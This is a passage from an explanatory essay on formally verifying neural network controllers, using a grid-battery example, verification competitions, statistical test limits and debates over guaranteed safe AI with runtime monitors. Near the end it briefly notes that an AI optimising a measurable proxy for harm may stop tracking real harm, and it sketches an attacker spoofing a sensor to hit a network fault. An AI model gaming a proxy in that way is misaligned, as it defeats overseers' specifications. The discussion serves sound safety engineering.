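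Other verifiers treat the switches as logical statements. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) include one called NeuralSAT in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. NeuralSAT uses a search method from the solvers that check software and circuits. It assumes that some neurons are on and others off, and calculates what the network could output. If those assumptions can't lead to a violation, it records a rule that excludes every other combination containing the same conflicting assumptions.

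Exact verification is difficult because each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of combinations to consider, so 50 such neurons allow more than 10¹⁵. Good bounds eliminate most of these combinations, but not reliably. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for it takes exponentially long in the worst case.

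Splitting the inputs has the same problem. Four pieces were enough for one variable, but cutting each of twelve variables into four would produce almost 17 million pieces. A verifier may therefore run out of time and return "unknown", which doesn't establish whether the controller is safe.

### Following the controller through time

In the battery example, the whole permitted range is an invariant set, but this is often not the case. Suppose the model also tracked the battery's charge. A deviation of 0.4 with an empty battery is within the limit, but two disturbances of 0.1 in a row would push the deviation past it. A proof would have to show that the system never reaches a deviation of 0.4 with an empty battery.

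Reachability analysis does this by starting with every allowed initial state and calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period covered. If the battery's deviation starts within ±0.5, it is within ±0.3 after one second, ±0.22 after two and ±0.171 after five. The analysis gives an engineer a margin as well as a yes-or-no answer, because after five seconds the deviation uses at most about a third of the permitted range.

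Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because the error in each step carries into the next. With unsplit interval arithmetic, a starting range of ±0.1 grows to ±0.24, then ±0.436, and after three seconds ±0.71, which is past the limit. The true range at that point is only ±0.162.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, explain that the analysis must also cover the time between control actions, because a system could leave the safe region and return before the next action. They add that a guarantee for all time requires the states reachable at one step to lie inside the set from the step before, which makes that earlier set invariant. For a simulated wheeled vehicle, Chaudhury and colleagues calculated a set for step 23 that lay inside the one for step 22, so the vehicle could never leave the step 22 set.

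For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always decide exactly which states are reachable. Verifiers instead calculate a slightly larger set that includes every reachable state. A proof based on this larger set is still valid, but some safe controllers will fail the check.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate can prove safety without following the system step by step. It is a function of the state whose properties imply the specification. A barrier certificate B separates the states the system can visit from the unsafe ones. In discrete time, it has to satisfy three conditions:

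- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x_next) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never reach a state where B is positive. For the battery, B(x) = x² − 0.25 works. B is zero at the limits of ±0.5, and from anywhere inside them its next value is at most 0.3² − 0.25 = −0.16.

A Lyapunov function V works more like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must not increase as the system moves. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) writes this last condition in continuous time as dV/dt ≤ 0 and gives the sum of the squared state variables as an example of V. If V always decreases when the system is away from the target, the system also moves towards the target, which a barrier certificate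 doesn't guarantee.

For the battery, V(x) = x² falls to 0.16 of its value each second when there is no disturbance. With disturbances of up to 0.1, V is certain to fall only while |x| is above 1/6 (about 0.167). Below that, a disturbance can push the deviation up as fast as the battery brings it down. The deviation may therefore never settle at exactly zero, but it always returns towards a narrow band around zero.

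Finding a suitable function is much harder when a neural network controls a complicated plant, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training only encourages the inequalities to hold at sampled states, so a verifier then has to check all the states in between. The training itself doesn't need to be trusted, because a correct verifier will reject the trained function if it is wrong.

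The VNN-COMP competition includes tasks of this kind. In one, a network controls a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, and a second network serves as its Lyapunov function, V. Verifiers have to check 80 randomly chosen regions, each containing the states where V lies between two values. The task replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. This makes the check easier, but the proof is then about the approximation.

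### Networks that plan a grid's output

Giraud and colleagues applied these methods to a much larger power-system problem, although not to a feedback controller. AC optimal power flow finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand while keeping voltages, line flows and generators within their limits. Exact solvers are slow because the equations are nonlinear. A trained network can predict a solution almost instantly, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the solution respects the limits.

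They trained neural networks for four test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. For each grid they generated 55,000 demand scenarios, with every load between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value. One type of network predicted the generators' power and voltage settings, and a conventional solver then calculated the rest of the grid's values. A second type predicted the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give all the other quantities. The second type was between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver.

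Each type of network came in two versions. Both were trained with penalties for violations in the training scenarios, and the second had an additional penalty based on CROWN's bound on the worst violation over the entire range of demand. After training, a binary search looked for the smallest limit that the verifier could prove the violation never exceeds. Each step tested whether the violation could exceed some value, then halved the interval in which the worst case might lie. Each search stopped after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

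The results for the 793-bus voltage network show how much tests and guarantees can differ. The figures are the amounts by which a limit is exceeded, in per-unit values, where one unit of voltage is the nominal voltage.

| Quantity | Training | Worst in 5,000 tests | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Generator active power | With worst-case penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |
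| Generator reactive power | Ordinary | 0.39 | 3,559 |
| Generator reactive power | With worst-case penalty | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| Voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Voltage | With worst-case penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

We can learn very little about the network from the figure of 3,820. If one unit of power is 100 megawatts, as is usual for these test grids, the figure is 29 times the grid's total demand. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose bounds and the time limits. The additional penalty cut this guaranteed maximum by a factor of 820 but left the worst test result almost unchanged, so most of the improvement probably came from making the network easier to analyse rather than safer.

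They describe their work as the first verification of all operational constraints for networks of this size. Verification here means that they calculated a guaranteed maximum for every type of violation. Most of these maxima are above zero, but some are zero. For example, they proved that the voltage network trained with the penalty never overloads a line on the 57-bus grid.

On the 793-bus grid, the guarantee allows voltages to exceed their limit by 0.35 units. That would be 140 kV on a 400 kV line, whereas the margin in Spain's rules before the blackout was 5 kV or less. The true worst case may be far smaller, but no operator could rely on this guarantee. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may need to be reduced further before widespread use. They point out that operators can cap a generator's setting at its limit. But the generator would then supply less power than the rest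 of the plan requires.

The plan also has to deliver the right amount of power to each customer, but the verified constraints don't include this requirement. On the 793-bus grid, the additional penalty improved the guarantees but reduced the average match with demand at individual loads from 89.5 to 84.9 percent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 percent for reactive power.

Even a proof of zero violations would cover only a steady state. Suppose the network sets a generator's output to 200 megawatts now and 400 megawatts five minutes later. Both settings may be within the generator's limits, but if its output can rise by only 10 megawatts a minute, the change takes twenty minutes. Giraud and colleagues leave such ramping limits to future work. Their equations assume a fixed set of lines, so the proof no longer applies once a line is lost. The equations also don't describe oscillations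 or relay trips like those in the Iberian blackout.

### Making a controller easier to prove safe

As in the power-flow results, training affected verification more than the controller's visible behaviour in a study by Chaudhury and colleagues. They trained two controllers for the same simulated vehicle, one with more emphasis on keeping CROWN's bounds tight. The vehicle moved almost identically under both, but the calculated reachable sets were much smaller for the controller trained with more emphasis on tight bounds.

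The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained on single states, as is standard, and the other on whole sets of states. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds to prove the standard controller safe and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. Another verifier, JuliaReach, proved only the set-trained controller safe. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

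Kresse and colleagues propose repairing a controller that fails verification. Their controllers divide the possible states into small cells and take the same action everywhere within a cell, so verification doesn't require bounding individual neurons. When the reachable set includes an unsafe state, their program searches for a different action that would keep the system safe. If it is too late to avoid the danger, as when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop, the program goes back a step and tries to change an earlier action. It then alters only the cells involved and repeats the verification.

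In an adaptive cruise control test, this procedure repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit a car travelling ahead at constant speed. The repairs took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only a definition of a collision and could try only full braking. The controllers' average performance score also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained controllers for another 200,000 steps with a method that rewards safe behaviour, but none of those controllers was safe in every test run.

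In another test, a car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether they removed a rare danger or a false alarm caused by loose bounds. That may not matter to someone who only needs a proof, but the repair isn't evidence that the original car would ever have crashed.

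### How large a system is within reach

The size of network that verifiers can handle depends heavily on the question. VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation, for example by checking whether any input in a given region can produce a forbidden output. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner and colleagues (2026) report eleven teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same family of methods as Giraud and colleagues.

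The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and its easiest problems allow only one pixel to change. One set of problems concerns optimal power flow, with networks of up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. A problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved it.

The competition also shows that a verifier can be wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it, which the organisers can check by running the network. They have no equally simple check for a claim that no violation exists. This matters more as developers write verifiers in new ways. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant.

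Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a verdict very close to a limit can change with the software or the order of calculation. A margin is therefore useful even in a proof. The battery's proof leaves 0.2 Hz between the worst case and the limit, so rounding errors of a millionth can't change the verdict.

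ARCH-COMP covers the harder case, in which a network repeatedly controls a plant. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems, and Sasaki and colleagues found the set of proved, disproved and unresolved cases almost unchanged from 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers had more than about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The 793-bus power-flow network takes about 1,000 inputs, but its verifier only has to check a single calculation.

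Within these limits, results vary by problem and by tool. All four tools proved in under four seconds that a cruise controller avoids getting too close when the car in front brakes, although the proof covers only the first five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds on a drone with twelve state variables, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting range a hundredth as wide. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem, even though simulations suggested the controller was safe. Kresse and colleagues certified three controllers for a docking task from the same competition, but they used their own cell-based controllers and repaired them first.

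Sasaki and colleagues also report that the tools gave opposite results for the same network, which was meant to balance a pendulum. Three tools modelled a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, modelled a controller that reacts continuously and found a starting position from which it fails. Each result applies only to a controller with the modelled timing.

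## Why is testing with a margin not enough for a neural network?

A beam that has held loads of 100 and 120 kilonewtons will also hold 110. Engineers rely on this inference when they test a structure above its working load and then trust it at every smaller load. The inference fails for a neural network, which can behave well at two inputs and badly at a third between them.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains mathematically how software differs from traditional engineering products. Parnas wrote that most of those products behave as continuous functions, so small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output, and there are "no hidden surprises". Older switching equipment had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer chips have far more states, but they contain many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively.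 Software has neither continuity nor this kind of repetition, and Parnas didn't expect better technology to change that.

Parnas's argument needs an adjustment for neural networks, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. But continuity doesn't limit how steep the output can be, so it can still swing from one extreme to the other between two neighbouring tests. Parnas also described hybrid systems, which switch between a few discrete states and behave continuously within each one, so engineers can verify them one state at a time. A ReLU network is similar, since it follows a linear formula for each combination of neurons that are on and off, but a large network has too many combinations to check one by one.

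### A fault between the tests

Suppose training has left the battery's network with a fault in a band 0.001 Hz wide around x = 0.37. Inside the band, the network outputs +0.3 instead of the correct value of about −0.185. The next deviation is 0.333 + 0.3 + w, which is at least 0.533 even with the most favorable disturbance. Everywhere else, the network outputs −0.5x as before.

An engineer who tests the controller at the largest permitted deviation, 0.5, with the worst disturbance, gets a next deviation of 0.3. That leaves a margin of 0.2, but only at the deviation tested. If the engineer instead tries 1,000 deviations chosen uniformly at random between −0.5 and 0.5, each test misses the band with probability 0.999. All of them miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. (The match with x = 0.37 is a coincidence.)

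About 3,000 tests would give a 95 percent chance of finding the band, and that many are easy to run. But suppose the fault appears only when three quantities, such as the deviation, the battery's charge and its temperature, each lie in a particular thousandth of their range. The fault then occupies a billionth of the possible inputs, and a 95 percent chance of finding it would require about three billion tests.

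Ordinary operation would reveal even less. As long as disturbances stay within 0.1, a correct action from anywhere within the limit leads to a deviation of at most 0.3, so the system won't enter the band from outside. Suppose that twice a year a large factory or export cable disconnects and pushes the deviation to between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. One such event in 200 lands in the band, so the controller breaks the limit about once a century. If the requirement is one failure in 10,000 years, that is a hundred times too often. Yet the operator has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure in the first year, during which the network responds to 31.5 million readings.

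### What a limit on steepness restores

A continuous network has to rise from −0.185 to +0.3 and come back down within the band. Its output therefore changes by 0.485 over a distance of at most 0.0005, which requires a slope of at least 970. A proof that the slope never exceeds 10, for example, would rule out this fault without anyone having to find it.

Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz bound. If the bound is L, two inputs that differ by d produce outputs that differ by at most L × d. The original network's true slope is 0.5, and with that as the bound, four tests cover the battery's whole range. The engineer tests deviations of ±0.125 and ±0.375, so every other deviation is within 0.125 of a tested one. The term 0.9x can add at most 0.9 to the slope, so the next deviation differs from the result of the nearest test by at most 1.4 × 0.125 = 0.175. The worst test result, including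 the disturbance, is 0.25, so the next deviation can never exceed 0.25 + 0.175 = 0.425.

This is the same inference the beam engineer makes. The margin at each tested point is large enough to cover any change before the next point, but the inference is valid only because someone has proved the bound on the slope.

Finding a good bound is difficult because the exact maximum slope of a large network is hard to calculate. A common shortcut takes the most that each layer can stretch its input and multiplies these factors together. For the battery's two-layer network, the factors are √2 and √0.5, so the bound is 1, twice the true slope. The same four tests still suffice, but the guaranteed maximum rises from 0.425 to 0.4875. In deeper networks the overestimates multiply, so a factor of two in each of ten layers makes the bound 1,024 times too large. With a bound of 1,000, the tests would have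 to be about 0.0004 apart, which requires about 2,500 tests for one variable and more than 10⁴⁰ for a grid over twelve variables.

Developers can instead restrict the slope during training, which makes the controller less responsive. If they capped the slope at 0.1, the battery could supply at most −0.1x, and the worst next deviation would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The controller would still meet the specification, but its margin would fall from 0.2 to zero. A cap also rules out controllers that have to switch abruptly, such as one that trips a breaker at a set voltage.

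An alternative that takes less computation is to check steepness only around the current input. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, describes ways to check whether every input within a chosen distance gets the same answer. Each check often takes as much computation as several thousand runs of the network, which may be too slow for a controller in operation, and covers only one neighbourhood.

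### How long a test would have to run

Without a bound on the slope, engineers can still try to measure how often the controller fails. Its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures can have a rate. If that rate is a constant λ, the probability of no failure during a test of length t is e^(−λt).

Suppose an assessor wants confidence C, such as 95 percent, that the rate is below λ. A controller that fails at rate λ or more should then have a chance of at most 1 − C of passing the test. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives

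t = −ln(1 − C)/λ.

The numerator is about 3.0 for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 for 99 percent, provided the test has no failures. One failure raises the 95 percent figure to 4.7, which applies to the system before anyone fixes the fault.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Test time for one unit | Test time for 1,000 independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 95% | 34 years | 12.5 days |
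| 1 in 10,000 per year | 95% | 30,000 years | 30 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 99% | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) | 525 years |

The same arithmetic applies to counted tests, such as the 1,000 failure-free runs of the simulated car that Kresse and colleagues later repaired. Those runs show only, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs would fail.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If they tested one unit, they would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, that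 engineers had no way to demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program had fallen from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing to find. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

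Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, applied the formula to self-driving cars in 2016. Human driving in America led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This target is much easier to test than one in a billion per hour, because human driving is much more dangerous than commercial flight.

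### What makes it harder for learned controllers

The formula assumes that the controller and its conditions stay the same, but retraining changes the controller. If developers retrain the battery's network to remove the fault at 0.37, the new weights could introduce another at 0.41, so a strict assessor would restart the test. A year without failures supports, at 95 percent confidence, only the claim that a controller fails fewer than three times a year. A single battery retrained every year could never support a stronger claim from its own record. Conventional software has a similar problem after each update, but its developers can often show which parts an update leaves alone, whereas retraining can alter every weight in a network.

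Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, also insists that future inputs must follow the same distribution as those in the test. He gives the example of a program with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the test records but sometimes occurs in a new installation, the program will fail there despite an excellent record. The relevant conditions may also be ones that nobody thought to record. In another of his cases, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

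Learned controllers have failed after small changes to their environment. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drone. The National Academies report similar results from car racing games. The drone's winning time on the original track was poor evidence of how it would perform on the altered one.

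Power grids change continually. *Learning to control in power systems* presents learning as a way to handle the growing uncertainty and variability from more renewable generation. But the same changes make old operating records less reliable as evidence about the controller. If large disturbances became ten times as frequent in the battery example, the faulty network would break the limit once a decade instead of once a century, even though its weights had not changed.

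A second battery with the same network offers no protection at x = 0.37, and even separately written programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than would be expected if their failures were independent. When versions are very reliable, tests may not reveal that they tend to fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the true rate could be once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, and a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Networks trained separately on the same data probably have a similar problem, because none of them has seen the rare cases missing from that data.

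Finally, an attacker can make a rare input common. Anyone with a copy of the battery's network could find the band in about 1,000 random tries. Suppose a factory then disconnects and the true deviation is 0.4. If the attacker shifts the sensor reading by just 0.03, to 0.37, the network pushes the next deviation to at least 0.56. With the original network, the same shift would change the correction by only 0.015. By waiting for each large disturbance, the attacker could cause nearly two breaches a year, even though the estimate of one a century was correct before the attack.

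### Faster tests and larger fleets

Most of these test times assume that a controller must run in real time, but a simulation can run much faster. Butler and Finelli accepted that this works for slow systems. They calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take only 16 days. They dismissed the approach for real-time systems because these usually need most of their computer's speed, and because checking whether each answer is right takes time.

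Neither objection applies to the battery. A modern processor can simulate one step and check that |x| is within 0.5 in about a microsecond. It could therefore simulate 4.6 billion hours in about six months, and a thousand processors could do it in less than five hours. For small controllers, the number of test hours is no longer the main obstacle.

But the result then applies to the simulated grid, and someone has to justify the simulation to the same standard. If the simulation omits a type of disturbance that occurs once in 10,000 years and always breaks the limit, the true failure rate is at least eleven times the target of one in a billion per hour, however many hours the simulation runs.

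Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs further. In one version, called splitting, the program copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues from there. If a breach requires passing through five stages, and one in 100 of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the probability of a breach is 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting can estimate this with a few thousand runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need tens of billions. The method works best when danger builds up gradually. A run can come very close to a narrow fault that involves many variables and still behave normally, so the program does not copy it. The method therefore depends partly on the smoothness that Parnas said software lacks.

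Fleets can also accumulate operating time quickly. A million batteries would reach 4.6 billion hours in about six months, if their operating conditions were independent. But frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a single grid, so all the batteries respond to almost the same reading at the same moment, and a million of them provide little more evidence than one. Cars provide much more because they drive on different roads. Both kinds of fleet, however, expose the public to the controller before the evidence is complete.

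Ladkin is also cautious about large totals of past use. He considers a company that wants to run critical software on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours. In principle, this is enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in ten million per hour. But each session probably contained a sequence of inputs that had never occurred before, and he doubts anyone could show that future sessions will follow the same pattern. He prefers simpler cases, such as a reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after each use. These statistics would also suit the battery's network, because its output depends only on the current reading.

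### Lower targets and physical limits

Butler and Finelli described two alternatives, but liked neither. Engineers could lower their reliability requirements to a level that tests can reach, or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. Lowering the requirements can be reasonable if something else provides the rest of the protection. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller fails no more than once per 100,000 hours on average takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 units on separate test benches could complete in about four months. Bayesian methods, which count evidence from before the test, may shorten this further.

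Engineers can also limit the damage that a wrong output can do. The Carnegie Mellon chapter uses Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, so even a tank with thinner walls can be safe.

For the battery, the equivalent is a smaller power converter. Suppose the hardware can't change the frequency by more than 0.05 Hz in a second, whatever the network outputs. At x = 0.37 the faulty network still pushes the frequency the wrong way, but the next deviation is now at most 0.333 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.483, so the fault no longer breaks the limit.

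If the deviation is below about 0.389 in either direction, no network output can push it past the limit. The engineer therefore has to show only that the network acts correctly when the deviation is between about 0.389 and 0.5 in either direction, which is less than a quarter of the original range. The disadvantage is that the smaller battery also limits what a correct controller can do. From a deviation of 0.5 with the worst disturbance, the smaller battery brings the next deviation to exactly 0.5, whereas the larger one would have brought it to 0.3. The smaller battery therefore protects against most of the network's possible faults but leaves no margin for larger disturbances.

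## How much of the physical world can a proof cover?

The proof about the battery in the frequency example shows that the deviation stays within 0.5 Hz if the grid follows the equation, the sensor reads correctly and no disturbance exceeds 0.1. Engineers who distrust such proofs usually accept the logic but doubt that anyone can know whether the conditions hold for a real machine. Computer scientists were arguing about this long before anyone tried to verify a learned controller.

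### The dispute over program proofs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs would never play the same part in software as in mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem largely because other mathematicians have read the proof, reused it and looked for mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so few people would read them.

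Proof checkers have since resolved much of this objection. A checker tests every step mechanically, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one with only 300 lines of code, so a sceptic can read the checker instead of the proof. Somebody still has to read the specification, because a checker doesn't test whether it describes what people want.

De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs lack continuity, change constantly and need complicated specifications. Parnas later used the lack of continuity as a reason to distrust tests. It is a problem for proofs too, since editing a program or retraining a network can invalidate the old proof. But a verifier can check the new version without human help, sometimes in seconds, so change is a smaller obstacle for controllers small enough to verify automatically.

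Leslie Lamport, who introduced the technical sense of "safety", replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. In a later note on the letter, he complains that the three had contrasted reasonable engineering with an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admits there were quite a few such supporters.

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, whereas a program acts as a cause in a physical machine. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Specialists replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, that he had misrepresented their goal and that they had never sought an absolute guarantee.

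Fetzer was right that no proof about an equation can show that a lithium cell will deliver its current, but this only rules out a promise of certainty. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) offers a more practical rule. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes that programmers routinely make assumptions that everyone knows to be wrong, such as that hardware never overheats. Each assumption needs to be addressed, but not necessarily with a proof. For the battery, engineers could use a calibration record, a spare sensor or a larger margin.

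### Guaranteed safe AI

Recent proposals rely on proof for much more than Fetzer's opponents did. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), because no machine can do what is provably impossible. Under their plan, drones and DNA synthesisers wouldn't operate without a proof of safety, and critical infrastructure would run only on software with a machine-checkable proof.

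They expect this software to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify easily. An AI would discover a method by training a network and then rewrite it as code with a proof. The rewriting is trivial for the battery, since the two neurons become the single line u = −0.5x, but it would be much harder for a network with a million weights.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more flexible version. It combines a specification and a verifier with a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. In the battery example, the specification is the 0.5 Hz limit, the verifier is the branch-and-bound program and the world model is the equation. If the verifier cannot produce an absolute proof, it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

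Andrew Dickson criticized both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

### Models that leave things out

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have the same limits, because they will apply only to simplified and uncertain models of the world.

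Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but replies that a vague model can still be correct. An engineer who can't predict a temperature may know that it will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that allows for every temperature below 50 covers the actual temperature. Specialists call this over-approximation. The battery's model already does this for the disturbance w, specifying only a range.

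The battery's proof can tolerate a lot of error in this way. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Value in the model | Proof still succeeds with |
|---|---|---|
| Largest disturbance | 0.1 | Up to 0.3 |
| Factor by which a deviation changes each second on its own | 0.9 | Up to 1.3 |
| Sensor error | None | Up to 0.4 Hz |
| Share of the requested correction that the battery delivers | 100 percent | At least 20 percent |
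| Delay before the correction | None | Less than one control step |

The proof holds despite large errors in its numbers, but not if it omits a mechanism that matters, such as the delay. If the deviation starts at 0.5 and the first correction arrives a second late, the next deviation can be 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The N-1 calculations in Spain had the same weakness, because they left out the overvoltage relays.

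A range can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose the model allows for the sudden loss of a power station, which lowers the frequency by 0.6 Hz in a second. No battery that reacts afterwards can meet the specification, so the verifier will reject every controller. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, thinks this problem is general. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both correct and narrow enough to prove anything.

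He also complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about advanced AI in general when explaining why the method matters. This criticism is fair for the wider programme but weaker for power grids, because engineers have good equations for lines, transformers and generators. Ammann names electrical grids as a good fit for the method and chatbots as a poor one.

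Even a good approximation may lack a proven error bound. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She concedes that nobody has certified how large the approximation's error can be. That matters little in table tennis, where a misjudged ball loses one point, but a proof about a grid would need that bound.

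Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the value of a proof whose model may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the battery, a power station that fails once a year makes ε about 1 in 31.5 million per second, so the guaranteed probability for a whole year is only about 37 percent. Raising it to 99.99 percent would require a model that fails only about once in 10,000 years. A proof can't establish that failure rate, so the evidence for it has to come from grid records and engineering judgement, which safety engineers already use.

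Both the 2024 paper and Ammann's reply therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks the plant against the model and hands control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but thinks a real guarantee would make them pointless. That seems wrong for a guarantee that holds only while the plant matches the model, since the monitor checks whether it does. But the monitor also has to act in time. When the power station fails, the frequency passes the limit within a second, before any backup can respond.

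### Unknown starting points and the wrong machine

Dickson also argues that a proof needs detailed and complete data about the initial state of the world. Ammann replies that this is true only of models that predict one exact future. The battery proof, for example, covers every starting deviation within ±0.5, so nobody has to know the actual deviation.

When measurements are missing, a proof has to allow for every state they might have shown. Spanish operators had no live measurements from most small solar installations, so a proof about their grid would have had to allow for any output from these plants, from zero to full power. That would have widened the range of possible disturbances and used up some of the margin.

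Dickson's other practical question is how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic authentication, which can show that a proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it. This would help against a swapped program, but on a grid the mismatch may have a more ordinary cause. Many relay settings in Spain differed from the rules, so a proof based on the documented settings would not have matched the actual grid. A signature can confirm which file a relay is running, but not whether the installer connected the relay to the right side of the transformer.

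### Harms without a definition

A proof also needs a precise specification, and many harms have no precise definition. Dickson doubts anyone will prove that a chatbot never misinforms or that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and has disputed borderline cases. Developers can specify something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but once an AI optimises for that measure, it may no longer be a reliable sign of harm.

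Supporters mostly respond by narrowing what has to be proved. Omohundro, in another comment on Ammann's post, says the proposal never required a proof of which DNA sequences are harmless. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This does simplify the proof, but the safety of the result then depends on the board.

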